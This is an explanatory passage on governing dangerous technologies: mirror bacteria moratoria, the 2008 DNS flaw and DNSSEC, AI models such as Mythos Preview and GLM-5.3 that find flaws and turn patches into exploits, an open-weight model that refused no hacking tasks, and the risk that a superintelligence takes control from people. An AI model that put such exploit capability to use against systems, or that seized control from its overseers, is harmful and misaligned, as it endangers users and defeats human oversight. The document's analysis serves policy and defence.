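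The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users. A trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, which may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up experienced researchers. The most worrying attackers may be skilled too. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. A trial on novices cannot show whether a similar group would still fail with today's models, which matters more than whether undergraduates would.

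## Mirror bacteria: scientists agreeing to stop in advance

A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical microbe whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. No group could make one today. Some biologists spent years working toward one, but in December 2024 several of them joined a public warning that it could be catastrophic and that nobody should make it. These scientists are trying to give up a technology before it exists, whereas DNA screening is meant to control one that laboratories everywhere already use.

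### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Life consistently uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would have the opposite form. The cell should work as well as an ordinary one, because its parts would still fit each other. Evolution could not produce it, because evolution works in small steps and all of these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

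A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because the defenses of other living things might not recognize it. Immune systems detect germs largely by the shape of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably cause animals to make antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If the immune system failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the microbe might multiply until it killed its host. It might not need special adaptation to humans or any other host, so the same strain could infect many animals and plants.

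Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can live on those. Mirror bacteria could be a black ball, because Adamala and colleagues could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans.

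Mirror bacteria don't exist partly because nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from nonliving parts, two of the paper's authors explained in Think Global Health. Chemists also cannot yet make mirror versions of everything a cell needs. The authors expect making mirror bacteria to become possible in 10 to 30 years. James Smith, another of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

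### From research goal to warning

Scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Funders nevertheless saw them mainly as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. The recipients were the University of California, San Diego, and Yale, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

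Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told the *New York Times* that the idea of making a mirror cell was "inherently incredibly cool" and that such a cell would be "a second tree of life" (Zimmer (2024)). The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose work covers biotechnology's dangers, at first had only a vague suspicion that mirror cells could be harmful. As the technology advanced, he grew more worried and raised the concern with biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a large funder.

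The 38 scientists who signed the warning in *Science* included Adamala, Esvelt and two Nobel laureates. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but proposed no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

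Mirror bacteria are probably the closest real example of what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability. Well-meaning scientists were working toward them with public money, and few had looked hard at what would happen if they succeeded. If mirror bacteria had been easier to make, someone might have made them before anyone analyzed the consequences.

Hardening offers little protection against mirror bacteria. Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but Adamala and colleagues warn that it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and that someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and another author, thinks even laboratories with the highest level of containment would be too risky. New antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could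 deploy them across whole ecosystems, so the remaining option is to agree not to build a mirror bacterium.

### Meetings, funders and advisory bodies

In February 2025, biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to mark fifty years since a conference there on genetic engineering. The organizers required endorsement from only 10% of attendees to publish a statement (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*), but nearly 100 people signed the one on mirror life. It said nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks."

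In June the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on the subject. Nearly a hundred experts attended its workshops, and the conference concluded that mirror organisms should not be created and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. Several American funders have done so, including Renaissance Philanthropy in November 2025. The British public funder, UK Research and Innovation, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

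Official advisers have mostly agreed with the scientists. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for governments to define "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. In February 2026, a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a group with chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China to draft policy recommendations (*Mirror Life Policy Working Group*).

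Nearly all of this is voluntary. The scientists who signed the statements can change their minds, and neither UNESCO's committee nor the UN board can make rules for governments. A funder's refusal binds only the people who want its money. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it bans agents according to their purpose, so it would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon and not one made out of curiosity or to manufacture drugs. Some policy researchers have suggested using the convention to ban mirror cells altogether, according to Ireland.

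So far the voluntary measures seem to be working. Two writers in Think Global Health said in 2025 that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of making a viable mirror cell, though this may refer to projects that have since stopped. The restraint so far is also weak evidence about what will happen later, because it is easy not to build something that nobody can build yet.

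### Is the warning overdone?

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur thinks current data suggest it could survive, but acknowledges that the natural environment might be toxic to it. Adamala and colleagues agree that it would have trouble finding food, but say that having few predators might make up for this. A microbe that competes badly in soil might still do well inside an animal that cannot fight it off.

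The evidence about immunity is also incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but nobody has shown how well a whole immune system would cope. One reason for doubt, Ireland reports, is that some of the sugars immune systems use to recognize invaders come in different forms in different species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test this next and says it should not be hard.

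A few scientists have suggested building mirror organisms to study the danger and prepare defenses. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, replies that this would turn a hypothetical risk into a real one. Researchers can instead learn a lot by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, or by putting ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image environment, where the mismatch would be the same.

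Even if the critics are right about survival, the case for restraint is fairly strong, because a whole mirror organism would offer so little benefit. Mirror molecules can make longer-lasting drugs, since the body has trouble breaking them down, and two medicines containing mirror-image amino acids are already on sale. But chemists can make such molecules without a living cell. Making some drugs somewhat more cheaply would not justify even a 1% chance of disaster.

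That argument gets weaker as the restrictions get broader. The main dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that builds proteins in cells. It would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. People in the biotechnology industry worry that such limits will stifle useful work. Founders Pledge, which funds the nonprofit behind many of the meetings, described a September 2026 summit in Singapore as the leading near-term opportunity to build consensus for prohibiting the mirror ribosome.

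Ellington also doubts that it makes sense to raise an alarm so far ahead of any threat. But Kalra and colleagues see few reliable early signs that someone is close to making mirror bacteria, and think containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If they are right, waiting for a clearer warning would mean waiting too long, as Bostrom feared with other black balls. AI could also shorten the estimate of 10 to 30 years, which dates from 2024.

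### Two earlier pauses

Scientists have twice chosen to stop a line of biological research because it might be dangerous. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

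The pause lasted about seven months. Berg later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories had observed it, and there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

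The history is also relevant to the fear that rules will drive useful research away. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for several months. It then passed its own safety law and later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

The second pause began in January 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year. The signatories seem to have kept their promise, but the two teams published their existing results during the pause.

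In January 2013 the researchers said that the pause had served its purpose, because they had explained the value of the work and governments had had time to review their rules. Laboratories that were in the United States or had American funding had to wait another month for new American rules. Many critics thought nobody had settled whether the experiments were worth the risk. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. That pause lasted until December 2017 and did not depend on the researchers' consent.

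Both voluntary pauses are good evidence that a small field can stop when its leaders ask, but poor evidence that it can stop for decades. The scientists who paused expected and wanted to resume. An agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year has less than a 1% chance of failing in seven months, but a 26% chance of failing within thirty years.

### As more laboratories become capable

Agreeing to stop is easier in some ways with mirror bacteria than it was in the two earlier cases. Recombinant DNA promised large medical and commercial benefits, and the flu researchers believed their work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a page from Glass's institute, JCVI, describes interest in mirror bacteria as "currently academic". No industry depends on them, so nobody needs to be paid to give them up, as poorer countries were with CFCs. There are also years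 left to write rules, whereas the flu researchers paused only after making the viruses.

A mirror bacterium would also endanger whoever created it. Unlike a state in a prisoner's dilemma, a country that believed the warning would gain nothing by building one, whatever its rivals did. Kalra and colleagues therefore worry about people who don't believe the warning, think they can control the risk, or believe they could use mirror life as a controllable weapon. The apocalyptic residual is a further concern, because people in this group might believe the warning and want to build one for that reason.

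People who honestly disagree with the warning create a unilateralist's curse, which gets worse as more laboratories become capable. Suppose that, in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model, the true value of going ahead is −2. The table gives the chance that at least one laboratory overestimates it enough to go ahead:

| Capable laboratories | Errors with a standard deviation of 1 | Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
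|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 1% |

With larger errors, a norm that holds quite well among three laboratories is almost certain to fail among 300. Better evidence helps a lot because it makes large errors rarer, which is a strong argument for the immune tests that Fady wants. But the second column is too optimistic, because laboratories that read the same papers can all make the same mistake, and people hold extreme opinions more often than the model assumes. Better evidence also won't stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

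The high cost currently provides a second check. A laboratory cannot spend $500 million without persuading a funder, so both would have to wrongly approve the project. In the model with larger errors, each has about a 2.3% chance of doing so. If their errors are independent and each laboratory has only one possible funder, the chance that any of 30 laboratories goes ahead drops from 50% to about 1.5%. A laboratory that can approach many funders is more likely to find one that says yes, so this check works best if nearly all large funders refuse. It would disappear if the cost fell enough for a laboratory to cover it from its ordinary budget. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to cut the cost and widen the range of actors who might try.

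Voluntary restraint therefore looks adequate for now, but it probably won't be in twenty years, and laws and treaties can take much of that time to negotiate. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror-image materials. This would resemble DNA screening, but it could start while there are few customers. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin by working with China and other scientific powers, sharing research and risk assessments openly, because a secret program, or an agreement only among allies, could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

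They also say the United States should commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. Having its own mirror bacterium would not protect a country from someone else's. Few governments would accept the same advice about nuclear weapons, because a country's own arsenal can deter a nuclear attack.

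## Software security and the case for defensive technology

Engineers can do very little to protect the world against mirror bacteria, but software is much easier to harden because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. In 2008 a group of companies took only a few months to make one of the internet's worst flaws much harder to exploit. They had to cooperate closely, but they didn't need a treaty or a regulator. The permanent repair is still far from finished 18 years later.

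### The 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system

The domain name system (DNS) turns names that people can remember, such as google.com, into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. When someone types a name, a server called a resolver, which their internet provider usually runs, requests the address from other servers. It then stores the answer for a set time, from seconds to days, so that it doesn't have to repeat the request.

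Attackers had long tried to send resolvers a forged answer before the real one arrived. A resolver that accepted the forgery would send its users to the attacker's site. This was hard to do because the resolver gave each request a random ID number, and the forged answer had to match it out of about 65,000 possibilities. An attacker who guessed wrong had to wait until the resolver's stored answer expired before trying again.

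While looking for a faster way to stream video, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found how an attacker could avoid the wait. As MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) explains, the attacker could request made-up names such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The resolver had no stored answers for these, so it had to send a new query each time, and each query gave the attacker another chance to guess. The forged answer also named a false server for all of google.com, so one lucky guess was enough to hijack the real site. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

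The fix was to send each request from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels that a computer uses for internet traffic. A forged answer then had to match the port as well as the ID. Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, put the number of usable ports at up to about 64,000, which gives

**65,536 IDs × 64,000 ports ≈ 4.2 billion combinations**

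As an illustration, suppose an attacker can send 1,000 forged answers in the tenth of a second before the real one arrives, and that stored answers last a day:

| | Chance per attempt | Time between attempts | Time needed for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 1.5% | 1 day | About 45 days |
| Kaminsky's attack | 1.5% | 0.1 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Kaminsky's attack after the fix | 0.00002% | 0.1 seconds | About 3.4 days |

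The fix left the flaw in place but forced attackers to flood a server for days, which its operator would probably notice. Attacks take less time over faster connections and against resolvers that use fewer ports, as many do. CERT (2008), a center that coordinates responses to security flaws, assumed about 16,000 ports, which would cut the 3.4 days to less than one. Hubert and van Mook described such measures as protection until DNS could be secured more fully.

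### How rival companies kept a secret

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so nearly every company's software had it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organization maintained the most widely used DNS software, and Vixie called in other experts. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*, 16 people, including some from Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, met at a Microsoft office on March 31, 2008. Many didn't know why they were there until Kaminsky began his presentation. CERT then contacted roughly 150 vendors, and the main ones released their patches together on July 8.

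The vendors had to release their patches together because attackers can compare new software with the old version and work out what changed. A company that released its patch early would have protected its own customers while exposing everyone else's. With so many vendors involved, one could easily have done so, an example of the unilateralist's curse. But they all wanted the same outcome, which made the situation something like an assurance game. Kaminsky also gave them a deadline by planning to explain the flaw at a conference on August 6.

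The choice of fix also helped keep the secret. Kaminsky wrote in CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration* that the programmer Daniel Bernstein had recommended random ports years earlier. Random ports protect against several kinds of attack, so the patch did not show which one had prompted it.

Secrecy made it hard to persuade people to act, a difficulty Szilard also faces in Bostrom's story about easy nukes. Administrators were reluctant to alter a vital system without being told why, and some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky won over several leading skeptics by briefing them privately. One of them was Thomas Ptacek, whose company posted the details on its website too early, 13 days after the patches came out. Attackers soon used the details to send some AT&T customers to a fake Google page full of ads.

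By early August about two-thirds of the vulnerable servers had the patch, while the group had expected 50% within a year. But 15% of Fortune 500 companies had not yet taken steps to install it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (2008). *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications*, by Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues, found many servers still without random ports months after the release.

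This was a success for voluntary coordination, but it depended heavily on who found the flaw. Kaminsky was well connected and wanted to fix it, but a criminal could have found it and said nothing. In 2009 Kaminsky told a congressional committee that internet security needed a coordinating authority, because the problems were "smeared across company boundaries".

### Why the permanent repair is so slow

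Engineers had been working on a better solution since the 1990s. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add a digital signature to each answer, so a resolver can reject a forgery no matter how many guesses the attacker makes. For this to work, the owner of a domain has to sign it and register the key with the operator of the level above, such as .com, and the resolver has to check the signature.

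In 2025 the global rate of signature checking was 36%, but only 7% of domains had a properly registered signature, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) puts the figure at 18% for the top 1,000 domains. About 10% of the requests received in September 2026 by Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, were for signed domains (TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*, 2026). Only 0.54% of requests were protected all the way to the user, partly because few users' devices and networks ask for the signatures.

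As Dagon and colleagues point out, the 2008 patch required changing only the resolvers' software. A few companies could write it, and anyone who installed it protected their own users immediately. DNSSEC, by contrast, protects users only when the domain they visit is signed and their resolver checks the signature.

Suppose signing a website's domain with DNSSEC costs the owner $100 a year, and would prevent $200 of losses a year if every visitor's resolver checked the signatures. If only 36% of visitors' resolvers check, signing prevents just $72 of losses, so the owner doesn't sign. Signing becomes worthwhile once the rate passes 50%. The Montreal Protocol had a similar tipping point, but its members used trade limits to get countries past it, and DNSSEC has had no comparable measure.

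A wrongly registered key can also make a website unreachable. DNSSEC's benefits are hard for users to see, whereas HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a website, long came with a padlock icon in the browser. According to Slashdot's *DNS Security is Important But DNSSEC May Be a Failed Experiment*, 96% of the top 1,000 sites use HTTPS. HTTPS also makes DNSSEC less urgent, because a browser will normally warn users if a fake site cannot prove its identity. But this protection isn't complete. Hubert and van Mook noted that some issuers of HTTPS certificates checked an applicant's identity only by email, which relies on DNS.

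A few institutions could greatly speed up domain signing. Switzerland, Sweden and several other countries already let software register the keys automatically for domains such as .ch and .se. The operator of .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, cannot do this without approval from ICANN, the organization that oversees internet names. Engineers have now published common guidelines that could help ICANN decide. Approval would remove much of the work for tens of millions of owners at once, though each domain would still need to be signed.

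### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start on a much larger scale. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely, and offered it to selected organizations so they could secure their software first. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million worth of model use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes it as "differential access".

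As in 2008, a small group learned of the danger before everyone else. But this time the danger was an ability to find a great many flaws, and one company chose the group's members. Organizations outside the group had to hope that the members would fix the software they all used.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people thought the two models were about equal because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests that were too easy for both.

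In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also found that the model outperformed earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks that required many steps.

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 3.6 times the 2025 average. However, these organizations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one new flaw in it, which was minor.

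Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got much more out of it. Version 150 of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The new model accounts for only part of the increase, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company's methods of directing the models had also improved dramatically.

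Early access therefore helped defenders, though nobody knows how much of the gain came from this model. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious. That saves time for the people who check the reports, who are often the bottleneck.

### Is the head start long enough?

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get equally good tools. Anthropic can refuse to serve a hacker, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Such models may also have few safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

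On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A few months earlier, Britain's AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), found the older GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

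Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, and six to seven months later was October or early November. Open-weight models may take longer than that to match it, because it was so far above the trend.

The 2008 patch gives a rough idea of what defenders can do in this time. If operators had patched two-thirds of the remaining vulnerable servers each month, as they did in the first, only about 0.1% of the original number would have remained vulnerable after six months. In practice the pace slows, because the most careful organizations patch first. In July 2026 about 3.5% of a sample of resolvers still held a DNSSEC master key that was revoked in 2019, according to Verisign (2026). The unused key is fairly harmless, but its presence suggests how long some systems go without attention.

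Six months is probably enough for Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of flaws in a month and update most people's browsers automatically. It is much too short for a hospital whose scanners run on software the manufacturer no longer supports.

But attackers don't always need to find flaws themselves, because they can study the fixes to learn where to look. They still have to turn the flaws into exploits, which was difficult even for AI earlier in 2026. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to do this with Firefox flaws, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them, which favored defenders.

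This advantage seems to have shrunk quickly. In a later test, Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits without human help. By October, Epoch AI had done something similar with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Firefox's code is public, so a fix is visible before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Users had to click only once for the attack to work.

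Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but this helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. For any given flaw, defenders may therefore have only the few days or weeks between when a fix is published and when it is installed. Software makers can shorten this gap by releasing updates sooner, or by keeping security fixes out of the public code until the update is ready. Both seem more useful than delaying the release of open-weight models by another month.

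The longer head start still matters for flaws that nobody has found yet. Defenders also get a new head start with each generation of models, provided the leading companies keep giving them early access. A company that released an equally capable model to everyone would end the head start at once.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Fixing software is one example of a broader strategy that Vitalik Buterin calls **d/acc**, which he set out in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defense, though Buterin also connects the letter with decentralization, democracy and differential technological development. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect against harm than to cause it, such as secure software, clean indoor air, faster vaccines and better tools for judging whether a claim is true.

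Bostrom would also speed up protective technologies, but some of his examples, such as tools for detecting secret weapons programs, mainly help governments control people. Buterin prefers defenses that work without a central authority. An air filter removes dangerous germs no matter who released them, and its owner doesn't need anyone's permission to switch it on. A world with many such defenses would have less need for a powerful body that someone might capture. Buterin's historical example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped local self-government survive.

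Assadi gives strong defense a more ambitious role. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may have happened this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

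Any of Assadi's three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Strong coordination among separate states could do the same. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each community could live as it liked without fear of conquest. If hunter-gatherers had been able to hold their land against any number of farmers, they could have chosen whether to farm.

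He doubts that we can avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. If he is right, the probability of such a future is at least the product of the chances that each condition fails. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that states then also fail to coordinate strongly, and a 60% chance that defense then gains no strong advantage either. The minimum is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. Anyone who thinks the probability is close to zero has to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will be met.

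Defense therefore appeals to people who distrust world government and doubt that states can coordinate. But secure borders don't protect a community from economic competition. If a neighboring country adopts an unpleasant practice that makes it richer, investors and skilled workers may move there, and the community may feel it has to adopt the practice too. Defense also does nothing about pollution that drifts across the border. And it would protect reckless governments as well as careful ones, since a country that nobody could threaten would be free to build mirror bacteria.

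### When defense costs more than attack

Defenders have to work to gain an advantage, and attackers often start ahead because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that the defenders have missed. If the defenders fix 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If they fix 99%, this falls to about 10%, and if they fix 99.9% on average, it falls to about 1%. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from fixing the last 10% of flaws, after a great deal of work that seems to achieve little.

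This calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. This is the best argument for programs like Glasswing, and for Mozilla's optimistic view that "zero-days", flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, will eventually run out. But programmers keep adding new code, and defenders have to search again after each addition.

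Physical defenses are harder to provide than software defenses because people can't copy them for free. Sending a patch to a billion phones costs little more than sending it to one, while cleaning the air in a billion buildings requires a billion sets of filters. An attacker can also choose the least protected building.

The market will not provide enough protection on its own. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a data breach that would cost it $1 million and its customers $9 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce expected losses by $500,000, but the company's share of that is only $50,000, so it will refuse to pay $200,000 for the safeguard. Customers could insist on better security if they could recognize it, but they usually can't. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) concludes that without good ways to measure security, the pressure to save money, meet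 deadlines and limit legal liability leads to insecure systems.

Nielsen extends his objection about the market to Buterin's d/acc, although Buterin puts more emphasis than Bostrom on making protective technology profitable. Laws that made software companies pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products would help, as would public money for defenses that benefit everyone. Both need a government, though an ordinary national government could do a good deal.

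Old equipment is another obstacle. Few manufacturers keep writing patches for products they stopped selling years ago, and owners may know little about the software in their machines. Better designs don't make existing equipment safer until somebody pays to repair or replace it.

Some threats may have no adequate technical defense. No known technology can reliably protect a city from a large nuclear attack, and nobody could give every wild plant and animal immunity to a mirror bacterium. Buterin's strategy can still reduce the number of dangers that call for agreement or policing, which would let governments concentrate on the few that can't be handled any other way. In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin himself supported preparing a way to temporarily slow the world's largest computing systems in an emergency, which would require a lot of international cooperation.

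### Why insecure systems often hold up

All this makes it surprising that so many insecure systems work fairly well. People type credit card numbers into computers full of malware and buy cryptocurrency in a market full of thieves. Nuclear-armed states have avoided using their weapons on each other for decades. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI notes that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. If theorists would have predicted disaster in each of these cases, they may be systematically too pessimistic, and people may find ways to live with the next dangerous technology too.

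One reply is that each system has held up for its own reasons. Banks flag and reverse unusual payments, and often require a second confirmation. Careful owners of cryptocurrency keep their passwords offline. Nuclear powers fear retaliation. None of these protections automatically applies to a new technology, so a long list of successes doesn't show that the next case will go well. It is more useful to ask what stopped attackers in each case and whether it would stop them again.

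The record is also less reassuring than it looks. Scams have cost many cryptocurrency owners their savings, and fraudsters stole on the order of $100 billion in pandemic relief. Nuclear weapons have nearly been used by mistake more than once. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of avoiding it for 80 years, so eight decades without nuclear war can't rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

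Analysts who look only for weaknesses in software will overestimate the danger, because they tend to miss the obstacles that attackers face after breaking in. A thief with a stolen card number still has to turn it into money without getting caught. Much of the card owner's protection therefore comes from outside the computer, from the bank's fraud department, the courts and the rules on refunds. This supports Buterin's view that defense can work without perfect security, but it is weaker support for doing without central authorities.

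Most of these protections also depend on attackers usually wanting money and on people being able to recover from the damage. Thieves don't want to destroy the payment system they steal from, and a card company can survive losing ten cents of every $100 to fraud because it spreads the loss across all its customers. Neither condition holds for someone in the apocalyptic residual with a pathogen that could kill billions. That person doesn't want anything a bank or court could withhold, and nobody could reverse the damage.

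## The race to build advanced AI

The companies building the most advanced AI don't want a catastrophe, but several of their leaders have said that their work could cause one. They carry on partly because they expect somebody else to build the technology if they stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these leaders' statements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

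The main worry is **superintelligence**, meaning AI much smarter than people at nearly every mental task. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in a new situation. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might permanently take control away from people. Any developer who takes this risk seriously should want time to check a system before using it.

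### Why a careful leader might launch too soon

In a note to his paper, Bostrom gives a race to superintelligence as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. A few powerful actors have a reason to risk everyone's lives, even though none of them intends harm.

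Suppose the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it launches now, and another year of work would cut that to 2%. A less careful rival would launch with a 20% risk. If the leader waits, and the rival has a probability *p* of launching first, the overall risk is 20% × *p* + 2% × (1 − *p*). Waiting is safer only if *p* is below about 44%, so even a leader that cares only about safety should launch now if it thinks *p* is higher. The rival may be making the same calculation, because each developer tends to think of itself as the careful one.

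Fear of losing could also make governments accept risks they would normally find outrageous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. When Manhattan Project scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

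### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
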